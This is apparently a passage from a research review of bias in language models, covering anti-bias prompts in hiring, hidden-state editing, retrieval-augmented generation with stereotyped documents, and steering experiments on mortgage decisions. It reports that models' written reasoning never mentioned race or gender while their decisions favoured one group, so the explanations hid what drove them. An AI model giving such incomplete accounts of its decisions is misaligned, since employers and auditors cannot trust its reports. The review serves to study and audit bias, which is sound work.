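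This test is another measurement of outputs, although the paper describes it as a probe of the model's stored associations. It doesn't examine hidden states, and each score comes from a single run. The model also has to assign every word to one of two groups, so it might treat the exercise as a question about which words people commonly associate with each group. The test therefore measures expressed bias under an unusual prompt and leaves open whether a persona changes encoded bias.

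According to the paper's limitations section, the personas tested were short trait descriptions, and longer personas or worked examples might have a larger effect. The result also does not extend to instructions that forbid discrimination outright.

### Hiring prompts that pass a simple test

Such instructions worked well in simple tests. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model on 116 short invented scenarios, such as decisions about jobs and credit. According to Karvonen and Marks, the team found that simply asking the model not to let race, gender or age influence its decision effectively reduced bias. A second team got a similar result with real CVs.

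Karvonen and Marks first reproduced this success with more than 100 real CVs from IT workers, then added details that a real employer might include. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, so a negative figure means White candidates did better. Each figure is an average across four anti-bias instructions. The last column shows the results after editing the model's hidden states, which the researchers did only in the open models.

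| Model | Simple prompt | With text about Meta | With text about Meta and internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |

The text about Meta combined its careers page with the company's name and the job's locations. With one of the four instructions, Mistral's gap reached 15 points. Female candidates also did better than male ones, usually by a smaller margin.

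Part of the change may come from a stricter standard. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates under the simple prompt but only 40% with the text about Meta. A model that interviews nearly everyone has few borderline candidates, and those are the only ones for whom a small bias can change the decision. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4 Sonnet's racial gap was 0.5 points when it accepted 79% of candidates with the simple prompt under one instruction, and 7.5 points when it accepted 82% with the Meta text under another.

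Every run included the anti-bias instruction, so there are two possible explanations. In the simple test, the instruction may have suppressed a bias that the company text then brought back. Or these models may have had no bias to suppress until the company text elicited one. In either case, a good result on the simple prompt did not carry over to the longer one.

The effect also depends on how the model answers. When the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the decision, the racial gap with the Meta text averaged between 0 and 4 points in the three commercial models. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top tenth of applicants, the gap rose to between 5 and 8 points. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in these tests because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for explanations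 may amplify bias. An employer therefore can't count on a request for reasoning to make decisions fairer.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the bias in favour of Black and female candidates came from the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gap was about as large after they deleted it. They also found the same direction of bias with text from Palantir for a job in Texas. The anti-bias instructions do not fully explain the bias either, though a model might overreact to them. The gap appeared even under an instruction that explicitly forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Using a prompt with no anti-bias instruction, Gao and colleagues found that models which favour Black-coded names also tend to favour female-coded ones.

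Removing names did not eliminate the bias. When a line about a college alumni network was the only cue, candidates from historically Black colleges had a 7.6-point advantage in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on anonymised CVs from Singapore and found that listed languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies helped reveal gender. Names can still be the main cue where other signals are weak. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that deleting the name from Japanese-format CVs removed nearly all of the gender bias that a fairness instruction had failed to reduce.

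Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. An employer who reads a sample of explanations could therefore find each one reasonable and miss a ten-point gap.

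### Editing the race direction

Because instructions had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried an internal method, affine concept editing. They ran the invented scenarios from the 2023 study through each model and averaged the hidden states for each group. At a given layer, let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the averages for White and Black people, and let $\sigma$ hold the standard deviation of each coordinate. The race direction is

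$$u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + 0.0001}$$

where the division is coordinate by coordinate and the small constant prevents division by zero. The midpoint between the two groups along this direction is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

They did the same for gender. While the model runs, the edit replaces each hidden state $v$ with

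$$v' = v - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race},\, \text{gender}\}} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\, u_d$$

at every token and every layer. Suppose the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at −1. The midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every hidden state to 1 along that direction. Directional ablation would instead move them all to 0. In early trials, ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers, which is why the researchers chose the midpoint.

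The edit brought average gaps below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college cues, so the directions seem to represent something more general than names. The results for single instructions are less consistent. Under one, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's advantage for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

All of these runs kept the anti-bias instruction in the prompt. Changing the race and gender directions closed most of the gap, so the models had still been using information along those directions after being told not to. Other directions may still encode race or gender after the edit. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop these attributes from influencing decisions, not to erase every trace of them.

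Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed who got interviews. An employer would want to know how, and the gap between acceptance rates doesn't show it. With the Meta text, Gemma-3 12B had accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. After the edit, it accepted 67% of both. Mistral's acceptance rate stayed at about 33% for White candidates but fell from 45% to 33% for Black candidates.

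Karvonen and Marks also looked for early signs of bias inside models that had passed the simple test. When more race- and gender-related features influenced a model's decisions, the model seemed to show more bias later, in the realistic test. This would support the view that simple tests miss bias that is already present. However, the sample was small, and the researchers warn that their analysis left room for cherry-picking.

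### Where prompting beats training

Prompting did better than training in a broader comparison, although it looks weak in the hiring results. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods on seven models. One prompting method warned the model about bias, and another told it to reason step by step while avoiding stereotypes. The other two had the model recheck its answer or rewrite the question first. The training methods included fine-tuning on answers that contradict stereotypes.

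They used BBQ questions whose text does not settle the answer, and measured the share of responses that were not stereotyped:

$$\text{bias-free score} = \frac{N_{\text{opposed}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereotyped}} + N_{\text{opposed}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}$$

All six models tested with both methods averaged higher scores with prompting than with training. Llama 3.1 started at 52% and averaged 78% with prompting and 60% with training. All six also averaged higher with prompting on a second benchmark of five-turn conversations. Among Qwen models of different sizes, larger models gained more from prompting.

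GPT-4o-mini, which they tested only with prompts, improved the most with step-by-step reasoning:

| Response | No steering | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped person | 53.1% | 7.5% |
| Other person | 27.2% | 4.1% |
| "Unknown" | 19.6% | 88.4% |
| Bias-free score | 46.9% | 92.5% |

This is a real improvement, because "unknown" is the right answer to these questions, and the model usually gave it even though the prompt named only the two people and asked it to choose one. But when the model did choose a person, it favoured the stereotype about as often as before, 66% of the time without steering and 65% with it. Across all seven models, this figure ranged from 56% to 66% without steering and from 57% to 65% with step-by-step reasoning. The prompt mainly changed how often the models chose a person, and had much less effect on the bias in those choices. The comparison isn't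 exact, because the few questions on which a prompted model still chooses someone may be unusually likely to draw a stereotyped answer.

Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting works because models prioritize their context over what they learned in training, so a prompt can override a stored stereotype. If so, the stereotype would remain in the model and could return when the prompt changes. Training, by contrast, has to alter associations spread across the weights, which is harder to do without damaging other knowledge.

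Some of the training methods also did badly in the comparison. Fine-tuning on answers that contradict stereotypes teaches a model to pick a person even when the right answer is "unknown". After this training, Qwen3-8B's share of "unknown" answers fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and its score fell from 50% to 40%. One training method beat every prompt on an older DeepSeek model, scoring 94%, but it lowered that model's score on a test of everyday reasoning by 15 points. The method trains a deliberately biased copy of the model and subtracts what the copy learned.

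In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reach a much less favourable conclusion about prompting. They also used BBQ, but included the questions whose text does settle the answer. This is what happened when they added one short anti-bias phrase to the prompt for Mistral-7B:

| Question and answer | No steering | Anti-bias phrase |
|---|---|---|
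| Unanswerable question, "unknown" (correct) | 35.9% | 90.0% |
| Answerable question, correct person | 77.3% | 17.1% |
| Answerable question, "unknown" (wrong) | 13.4% | 77.1% |

The phrase made Mistral say "unknown" to almost everything. BBQ's own bias score hides the damage because it leaves those answers out. For answerable questions, it is

$$s = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{all answers except "unknown"}}}\right) - 1$$

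On this measure, Mistral improved from 4.7% to 3.1% (zero is ideal), but it stopped answering most questions correctly. GPT-3.5 lost less accuracy, falling from 89% to 71% on answerable questions with step-by-step reasoning.

Yang and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option. On the unanswerable questions, Mistral without steering chose the stereotyped person 57% of the time and the other person 42%. With step-by-step reasoning, the split was 49% to 48%. The prompt may therefore have reduced the bias itself rather than only encouraging evasion. But wrong answers to the answerable questions also rose from 12% to 33%, and a model that guesses more will move towards an even split whether or not it is fairer.

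The trade-off has also appeared in newer models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that anti-bias prompts for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 raised accuracy on unanswerable questions but sharply lowered it on answerable ones.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used different questions. Xu and colleagues tested only questions for which "unknown" is correct, so a prompt that made a model more cautious also made it more accurate. Yang and colleagues included questions for which the same caution is a mistake. A prompt can therefore do very well on one test and badly on the other while having the same effect on the model.

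This may also help explain why anti-bias prompts worked much better on BBQ than in the realistic hiring tests. A cautious model can answer "unknown" on BBQ, but a screening prompt that accepts only "Yes" or "No" forces it to choose, and a candidate who gets a "No" isn't interviewed.

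## What retrieved documents change

An instruction can make a model more cautious, but it adds no information about the case. Retrieved documents can. Engineers call the automatic version of this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe its usual steps. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When a query arrives, the same model turns it into a vector $q$, and the software ranks the passages by how close their vectors $d$ are to it, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

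$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The software then pastes the top few passages into the prompt, and the language model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, lists as an advantage that an operator can update the system's information by replacing the collection.

Retrieved documents could reduce bias in two ways. Suppose a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. If the system retrieves minutes showing that the man took the notes, the model doesn't have to guess. If it retrieves an article about male secretaries, the correct answer is still "unknown", but the model may be less likely to pick the woman. However, the article only counters one generalisation with another, and it could make the model too likely to pick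 the man.

### When a document contradicts the model

Both routes depend on the model following the document over what it learned in training. Researchers have mostly studied this with facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98% of the time. When the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85% for Claude, 84% for GPT-5.5 and 96% for Gemini. In that condition, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer less often on well-known subjects.

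Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata added this instruction on 100 of the questions and left the false sentence in the prompt, the models followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, followed the instruction much less reliably. So a document can determine almost every answer even though the model can still give its old one.

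Older experiments gave different results on whether models follow their stored knowledge or the retrieved document. In one, models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. The first experiment swapped a name in a passage whose other details still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. Length may matter too, since *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that as the context grew, models relied more on stored knowledge that conflicted with it.

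The model seems to process this conflict in its middle layers. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes to detect whether the evidence in a prompt contradicted what Llama 3 8B had learned. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers and reached about 90% accuracy around layer 14. Probes trained to predict which source the model would follow peaked slightly later, around layer 16.

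*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads", attention heads that promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. However, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that two of the top four context heads for one type of conflict promoted the stored answer in another type.

A simpler mechanism may control these heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a context such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to use the context or to ignore it. In each of three model families, they found a single direction in one layer that controls this choice. Moving the hidden state along that direction switches the answer between "England" and "France", even in versions of the models that weren't fine-tuned for the task.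 Both answers must therefore be recoverable at that layer, whichever one the model gives.

Unlike a fact about Paris, a stereotype is a tendency rather than a single stored answer. These results make it likely that a fair document can override a stereotype without erasing it, but they aren't a test of this.

### Collections of stereotypes

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, controlled what the model could retrieve. From nine bias datasets they built a collection of 64,142 sentences, each of which they treated as a document. The sentences came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive", so the researchers could also make one collection of stereotypes and another of counter-stereotypes. They then put BBQ questions about gender, age, race and religion to the models, with the ten closest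 sentences in the prompt. On questions that the text does not settle, the bias score is

$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{opposed}}}{n_{\text{all answers}}}$$

These are the scores on English gender questions for six of the 16 models:

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
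| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.3 | 39.8 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| LLM-jp 13B | 18.0 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score in all 16 models, including those that showed almost no bias without documents. Zhang and colleagues write that counter-stereotyped documents lowered it in every model, but their figures show small rises in three, including o4-mini and the large Qwen model. The mixed collection raised the score in eight models and lowered it in the other eight.

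The pattern was similar in other languages, for which the documents were machine-translated. On Chinese gender questions, the average score across five models was 9.0 without documents, 31.8 with stereotyped documents and −8.3 with counter-stereotyped ones. On Japanese gender questions, stereotyped documents raised the average from 1.5 to 11.2. Japanese age questions were an exception, as the score was about 24 with or without stereotyped documents.

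When the BBQ text did settle the question, the retrieved sentences had much less effect on average. This supports the first route to fairness, in which evidence about the case leaves less room for a generalisation. Even so, on settled gender questions, Mistral's accuracy gap in favour of stereotyped answers grew from 0.5 to 14.1 points when it was given stereotyped documents.

Retrieved documents can also stop a previously effective prompt from reducing bias. One method first replaces the words for social groups with placeholders, then uses the model's provisional answer in a second prompt that tells it to ignore stereotypes. Without documents, this cut the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 10.0 to 0.7. With stereotyped documents, it cut Qwen's score only from 24.0 to 23.0, but GPT-3.5's from 14.5 to 0. Having another model rewrite the documents as neutral summaries worked more consistently,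 lowering the score in all four models tested, though Qwen2.5 7B's fell only to 18.3.

### Ordinary documents

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, object that a one-sentence document is unlike what real systems retrieve. They used passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia or from a sample of web pages, and gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the five closest. The main test combined StereoSet, WinoBias and a similar benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. The model filled a blank with either a stereotyped word $s$ or an opposed word $a$, and each sentence scored

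$$\max\{0,\ \log P(s) - \log P(a)\}$$

In two further tests, the model completed sentences about different groups (BOLD) and replied to remarks such as "How do you feel about Deaf people?" (HolisticBias). Their scores measure how much features such as sentiment or emotion differ between groups. Together, the three tests covered more than 13 types of bias.

| Test | No documents | Wikipedia | Web pages |
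|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Fill in the blank, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| BOLD | 6.32 | 5.31 | 4.78 |
| HolisticBias | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, documents lowered all three scores. In the fill-in test, bias fell for nine of ten types and rose for socioeconomic status. The fill-in score fell from 2.72 to 2.33. If the logarithms are natural, a stereotyped word went from about 15 times as probable as the opposed one to about ten times as probable, so a large bias remained. With Mistral 7B, however, the fill-in score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web pages.

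Some of the fall may not be a gain in fairness. The fill-in score counts a preference for the opposed word as zero instead of letting it offset a stereotype. Two sentences with log differences of +3 and −3 therefore average 1.5, although the model has no net preference. If documents weaken both preferences, to +2 and −2, the score drops to 1.0 even though the net preference is still zero. Parihar and Cheng also changed the wording of the prompt when they added documents, and they did not test irrelevant passages of the same length, which would have shown whether the content mattered.

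The same arithmetic could explain part of the rise with step-by-step reasoning. A model that has just argued for one word is likely to give it a very high probability, and log differences of +5 and −5 would average 2.5. Parihar and Cheng suggest instead that reasoning gives the model explicit justifications for stereotypes. Whichever explanation is right, the rise came from combining reasoning with documents, since reasoning without documents barely changed the overall score. The rise doesn't contradict GPT-4o-mini's improvement with such reasoning on BBQ, where the model could answer "unknown".

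### Why the findings differ

The two studies differ mainly in their documents. One supplied ten sentences chosen for their stereotypes, and the other supplied encyclopaedia and web text that usually added no stereotype. The mixed collection, which split the models evenly, falls between the two. The scores also measure different things, since one subtracts opposed answers from stereotyped ones and the other ignores preferences for the opposed word.

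A third study, *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026), got both results with one set-up. Each of its questions has two acceptable answers, one from each of two groups. For example, one question asks for an influential philosopher, and the options are Plato and Susanne Langer. A score of −1 means the system always chose the man or the liberal view, and 1 means it always chose the woman or the conservative view.

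Whether retrieval reduces bias depends on how the documents lean compared with the model. Adding one document from a politically balanced collection moved Llama 3.1 8B's politics score from −0.72 to −0.30. When the collection was mostly about men, one document moved the model's gender score from −0.07 to −0.80. The retrieved documents, about 90% of which described men, also scored −0.80. The model was largely following its prompt, which told it to answer from the context.

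### Ranking documents for fairness

If the lean of the documents matters this much, an engineer can try to choose it. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, fine-tuned embedding models to favour documents about women or conservative views, and connected them to six language models. The system's bias $R$ was close to a linear function of the bias $E$ of the retrieved documents:

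$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the language model's own bias, $s$ is its sensitivity to the documents and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the formula misses. The embedding model that brought $R$ to zero was usually biased in the opposite direction to the language model. With invented values of $L = -0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, balanced documents leave $R$ at −0.4. Bringing $R$ to zero requires $E = +0.8$, which means about 90% of the documents are about women. As in the toy model, this correction offsets the language model's own bias without removing it.

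Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to several documents, since a model may rely more on the first passage than on the fifth. They varied the mix of documents at each rank, measured the output and fitted a weight $w_p$ for each rank $p$. Their method, FARO, then looks for the ranking that solves

$$\text{maximise total relevance} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + b\right| \le 0.1$$

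where $E_p$ is the average lean of the documents at rank $p$ and $b$ is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced. FARO adds a small bonus or penalty to each document's relevance, depending on its group and rank, and finds the best ranking for each question. It repeats this with 81 strengths of the adjustment and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is within the limit. These are the measured scores with five documents:

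| Model | Politics, ordinary ranking | Politics, FARO | Gender, ordinary ranking | Gender, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.09 |

Across all runs, including those with two and three documents, measured bias ended within the limit in 17 of 24 settings. FARO reduced relevance only modestly, scoring between 0.81 and 1 on a scale from 0 (the least relevant selection possible) to 1 (the most relevant).

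The limit applies to the average over all questions, so stereotyped answers can cancel out. A system that named a man for every question about philosophers and a woman for every question about nurses could score zero. Refusals also count as zero, and Gemma refused 54% of the gender questions when given five ordinarily ranked documents. Zhao and colleagues warn about both problems but report refusal rates only for the ordinary rankings, so part of a gain could come from a change in how often a model answers.

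### Taking the documents away

The simplest test for concealment is to remove the documents and see whether the bias returns. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B's bias score more than doubled, from 11.8 with counter-stereotyped documents to 28.3 with no documents.

But this outcome was certain in advance. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so removing the documents returns the model to what it was before, including any bias it had. The same is true of deleting an instruction. The test measures how much the documents contributed, but it can't show whether the stereotype was active inside the model while they were there.

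Swapping the documents is more informative, because the result is not known beforehand and because companies do this whenever they update their files. When stereotyped documents replaced counter-stereotyped ones, the same Qwen model went from 11.8 to 39.8.

A swap may also help show where a bias comes from. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's score went from −0.5 to 12.2, the stereotyped documents might have supplied a bias that the model lacked or brought out one that it already had. If the model were merely following its documents, counter-stereotyped documents should have moved its score about as far as stereotyped ones did. Its score moved 12.7 points towards the stereotype with stereotyped documents but did not move away from it with counter-stereotyped ones. Stereotyped documents had the larger effect in 11 of the 16 models.

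The models would show that lopsidedness if they already leaned towards the stereotypes. It could also arise because "men don't know how to drive" is an odder sentence than its counterpart, and so less persuasive to any reader of ordinary text. Documents with invented stereotypes about invented groups would help separate these explanations, since a model can't have stored associations with a group that doesn't exist.

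### The missing experiment

To determine what happens to a stereotype while a fair document is in the prompt, researchers would need to compare the model's hidden states with and without the document. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, made such a comparison for factual questions. They recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token in three large open models when the prompt contained a relevant document, a misleading one, a random one or none.

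Random documents changed the model's final state a lot and often led the model to decline to answer, while relevant documents changed that state little. In Llama 4, the states with a relevant document started far from those without documents, moved closer after layer 35, and were near them by layer 46. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers increasingly rely on stored knowledge over the documents.

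If the same held for stereotypes, it would suggest that documents have only a passing effect inside the model. However, states can also converge because the model is about to give the same answer in both cases, and nearby states can produce different answers. With a relevant document, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 65% of one set of questions that it had got wrong without one. The plots compress thousands of numbers into two, so they could easily miss a change in something as specific as a gender association.

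No published study appears to have made this comparison for bias, so the claim that retrieved documents leave a stereotype in place inside the model is an inference from the unchanged weights. The inference is sound for the weights, which can produce the stereotype again in response to another prompt, but not for the hidden states, which the documents change.

The experiment would not be hard to run on an open model. A researcher could reuse prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" and put before each one either nothing, an article about male nurses, an article about female nurses, or an article of the same length on another subject. The article has to come first to affect the hidden state at "nurse". The researcher would measure that state's gender lean at each layer, using random directions as a baseline, and record whether the model continues with "he" or "she".

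It is also essential to run a control with an article about men in an unrelated job. An article about male nurses is full of words like "he", and attention could carry their gender to later tokens without changing the model's association between nurses and women. The control would show how much of the shift comes from those words alone.

If the article about male nurses reduced the lean to chance at every layer, and by more than the control did, the document would have switched the association off for that prompt. If the middle layers still leaned towards female while the model wrote balanced continuations, the association would be present but hidden. *CoRect* (2026) found something similar in question answering, where the correct answer often had a high probability in the middle layers but the final layers suppressed it. The researcher would then delete the gender direction with the article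 still in the prompt, to see whether the hidden lean affected what the model wrote.

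## Whether the remaining information affects decisions

A model's hidden states can encode a stereotype or an applicant's race without that information affecting its decisions. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states and observing the output. Activation steering adds a vector associated with a group, while directional ablation removes the part of each hidden state that lies along such a vector.

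### Adding and deleting

Adding a vector tests whether the information could affect the decision. If the decision changes, later layers can respond to the added vector. Deleting the information tests whether the model already uses it, because a model that relies on it for a given prompt should answer differently without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a consistent steering effect as evidence that a probe's direction influences behaviour, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls reading combined with steering a stronger test than either alone. But a direction that passes both tests may have no influence when the model runs without steering.

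Deletion is harder to interpret when the outputs are already fair, since there is no gap to close. In the toy model, where an applicant scores $q + 0.4g$, deleting the group information $g$ from inside the model has these effects on the gap between two equally qualified applicants:

| Version | Gap before deletion | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.8 | 0 |
| Instruction, fully followed | 0 | 0 |
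| Correction based on the name | 0 | −0.8 |

After deletion removes the bias, the correction still subtracts 0.4 for a group A name. Deletion can therefore open a gap between groups in a model that looked fair, which shows that the model was using the information in two ways that cancelled out. If deletion changes nothing, the model probably wasn't using the information, provided that no copy survives elsewhere.

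Deletion can also make a model look fair by breaking it. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave a small Gemma model invented university and job applications, varying the name on each to suggest four racial groups. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions on one application, averaged over applications and multiplied by 100. The score for admissions was 13.54, so the name changed the decision for between 27% and 31% of applications.

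They then searched for the 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, that best encoded race, and deleted them at one layer. The admissions score fell to 2.60, with acceptance rates between 61% and 65% for every group. In hiring, the same procedure reduced the score to zero, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. Replacing the race component with its average lowered the hiring score from 8.55 to 5.31 without a collapse in acceptances.

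### The mortgage experiment

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann used addition to test Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The prompt told the model to act as an expert underwriter and contained no fairness instruction, so any mitigation came from Google's training.

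Gemma approved about 27% of each group and made different decisions in only 22 pairs. Its confidence, measured as the logit for approval minus the logit for denial, did not differ significantly between the groups either. It isn't clear that instruction tuning had suppressed a bias, because the version of Gemma without it approved every application, leaving no earlier gap to compare. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the tuning from properties of the original model.

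To look inside, they took the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, where the model makes its decision, and averaged the differences within pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,\text{Black}} - h^l_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

The length of this vector rose from nearly 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 at the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and suppresses it just before answering.

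Hidden states can get longer from layer to layer, so a growing difference between them may only reflect that growth. The difference was starting to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but it was about 1% of the size of a hidden state at both layers. The final drop may also reflect scale, because models rescale the last hidden state before turning it into word scores, and the software library that the researchers used normally returns the rescaled state. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, dips slightly at the last layer, so the paired applications do not become more alike in direction there.

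The steering test used a sample of 100 pairs, in which Gemma approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. The test added $\alpha\mu^l$ to the hidden states for the 32 approved applicants with White names, with values of $\alpha$ up to 40. At layers 18 to 24, the largest $\alpha$ turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. It had little effect in early or late layers.

The late layers held the largest differences but responded least, so the researchers took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. All 32 decisions flipped at $\alpha = 10$. The researchers take this as evidence that the late difference is a usable racial signal rather than accumulated noise. But the layer 46 vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same $\alpha$ produces a much larger change, which could explain why a lower $\alpha$ was enough.

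Steering was also asymmetric. Pushing denied applicants with Black names towards the White average turned few denials into approvals. The comparison is not exact, because the starting decision differs as well as the direction. In Qwen2.5 14B, which also treated the two groups equally, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering was most effective on applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering disrupted the output so badly that the two permitted answers together had less than half the probability, so the resulting decisions are uninformative.

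As a placebo, they built difference vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions, so an arbitrary change of name does not produce the same effect. However, a shorter vector also steers the model less strongly at a given multiplier, so the placebo can't show whether the reversals depended on the racial vector's direction or just its length. Testing that would require a random vector of equal length.

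They also looked for information about race using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which a person can interpret. At four layers, they identified the features whose activity differed most between Black and White names after controlling for the financial details. None had an obvious connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

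### What a fortyfold push can show

At $\alpha = 1$, steering moves the average state for White names exactly onto the average state for Black names at that layer. The smallest shift in the mortgage experiment was five times as large. At $\alpha = 40$, the added vector was roughly 40% as long as the hidden state.

The audit had already tested a change of realistic size, since replacing a White name with a Black one alters every hidden state that depends on the name, at every layer, by the amount that occurs in practice. Gemma approved 409 of the applicants with White names and 397 of their 409 counterparts with Black names. If steering had only made Gemma treat a White applicant as Black, about 97% of the approvals should have remained. Instead, steering reversed nearly all of them, so it must have done something that changing the name does not do.

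A small invented model shows how this could happen. Let $g$ be −1 for White names and +1 for Black names, and let the score be

$$s = q - \max(0,\ g - 3)$$

No real applicant has a $g$ above 3, so everyone scores $q$, and deleting $g$ doesn't change any scores. The difference between the groups is 2, so steering a White applicant towards the Black average with $\alpha = 5$ adds 10. That raises $g$ to 9 and lowers the score by 6. Steering a Black applicant the other way lowers $g$ to −9 and doesn't change the score. The model reproduces both the reversals and the asymmetry, although race never affects a decision made without steering.

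Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. They show that common interventions often push hidden states outside the region that natural inputs reach. For example, suppose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Leaving the region is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can activate computations that the model never normally performs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described edits that work through a normally dormant part of a network.

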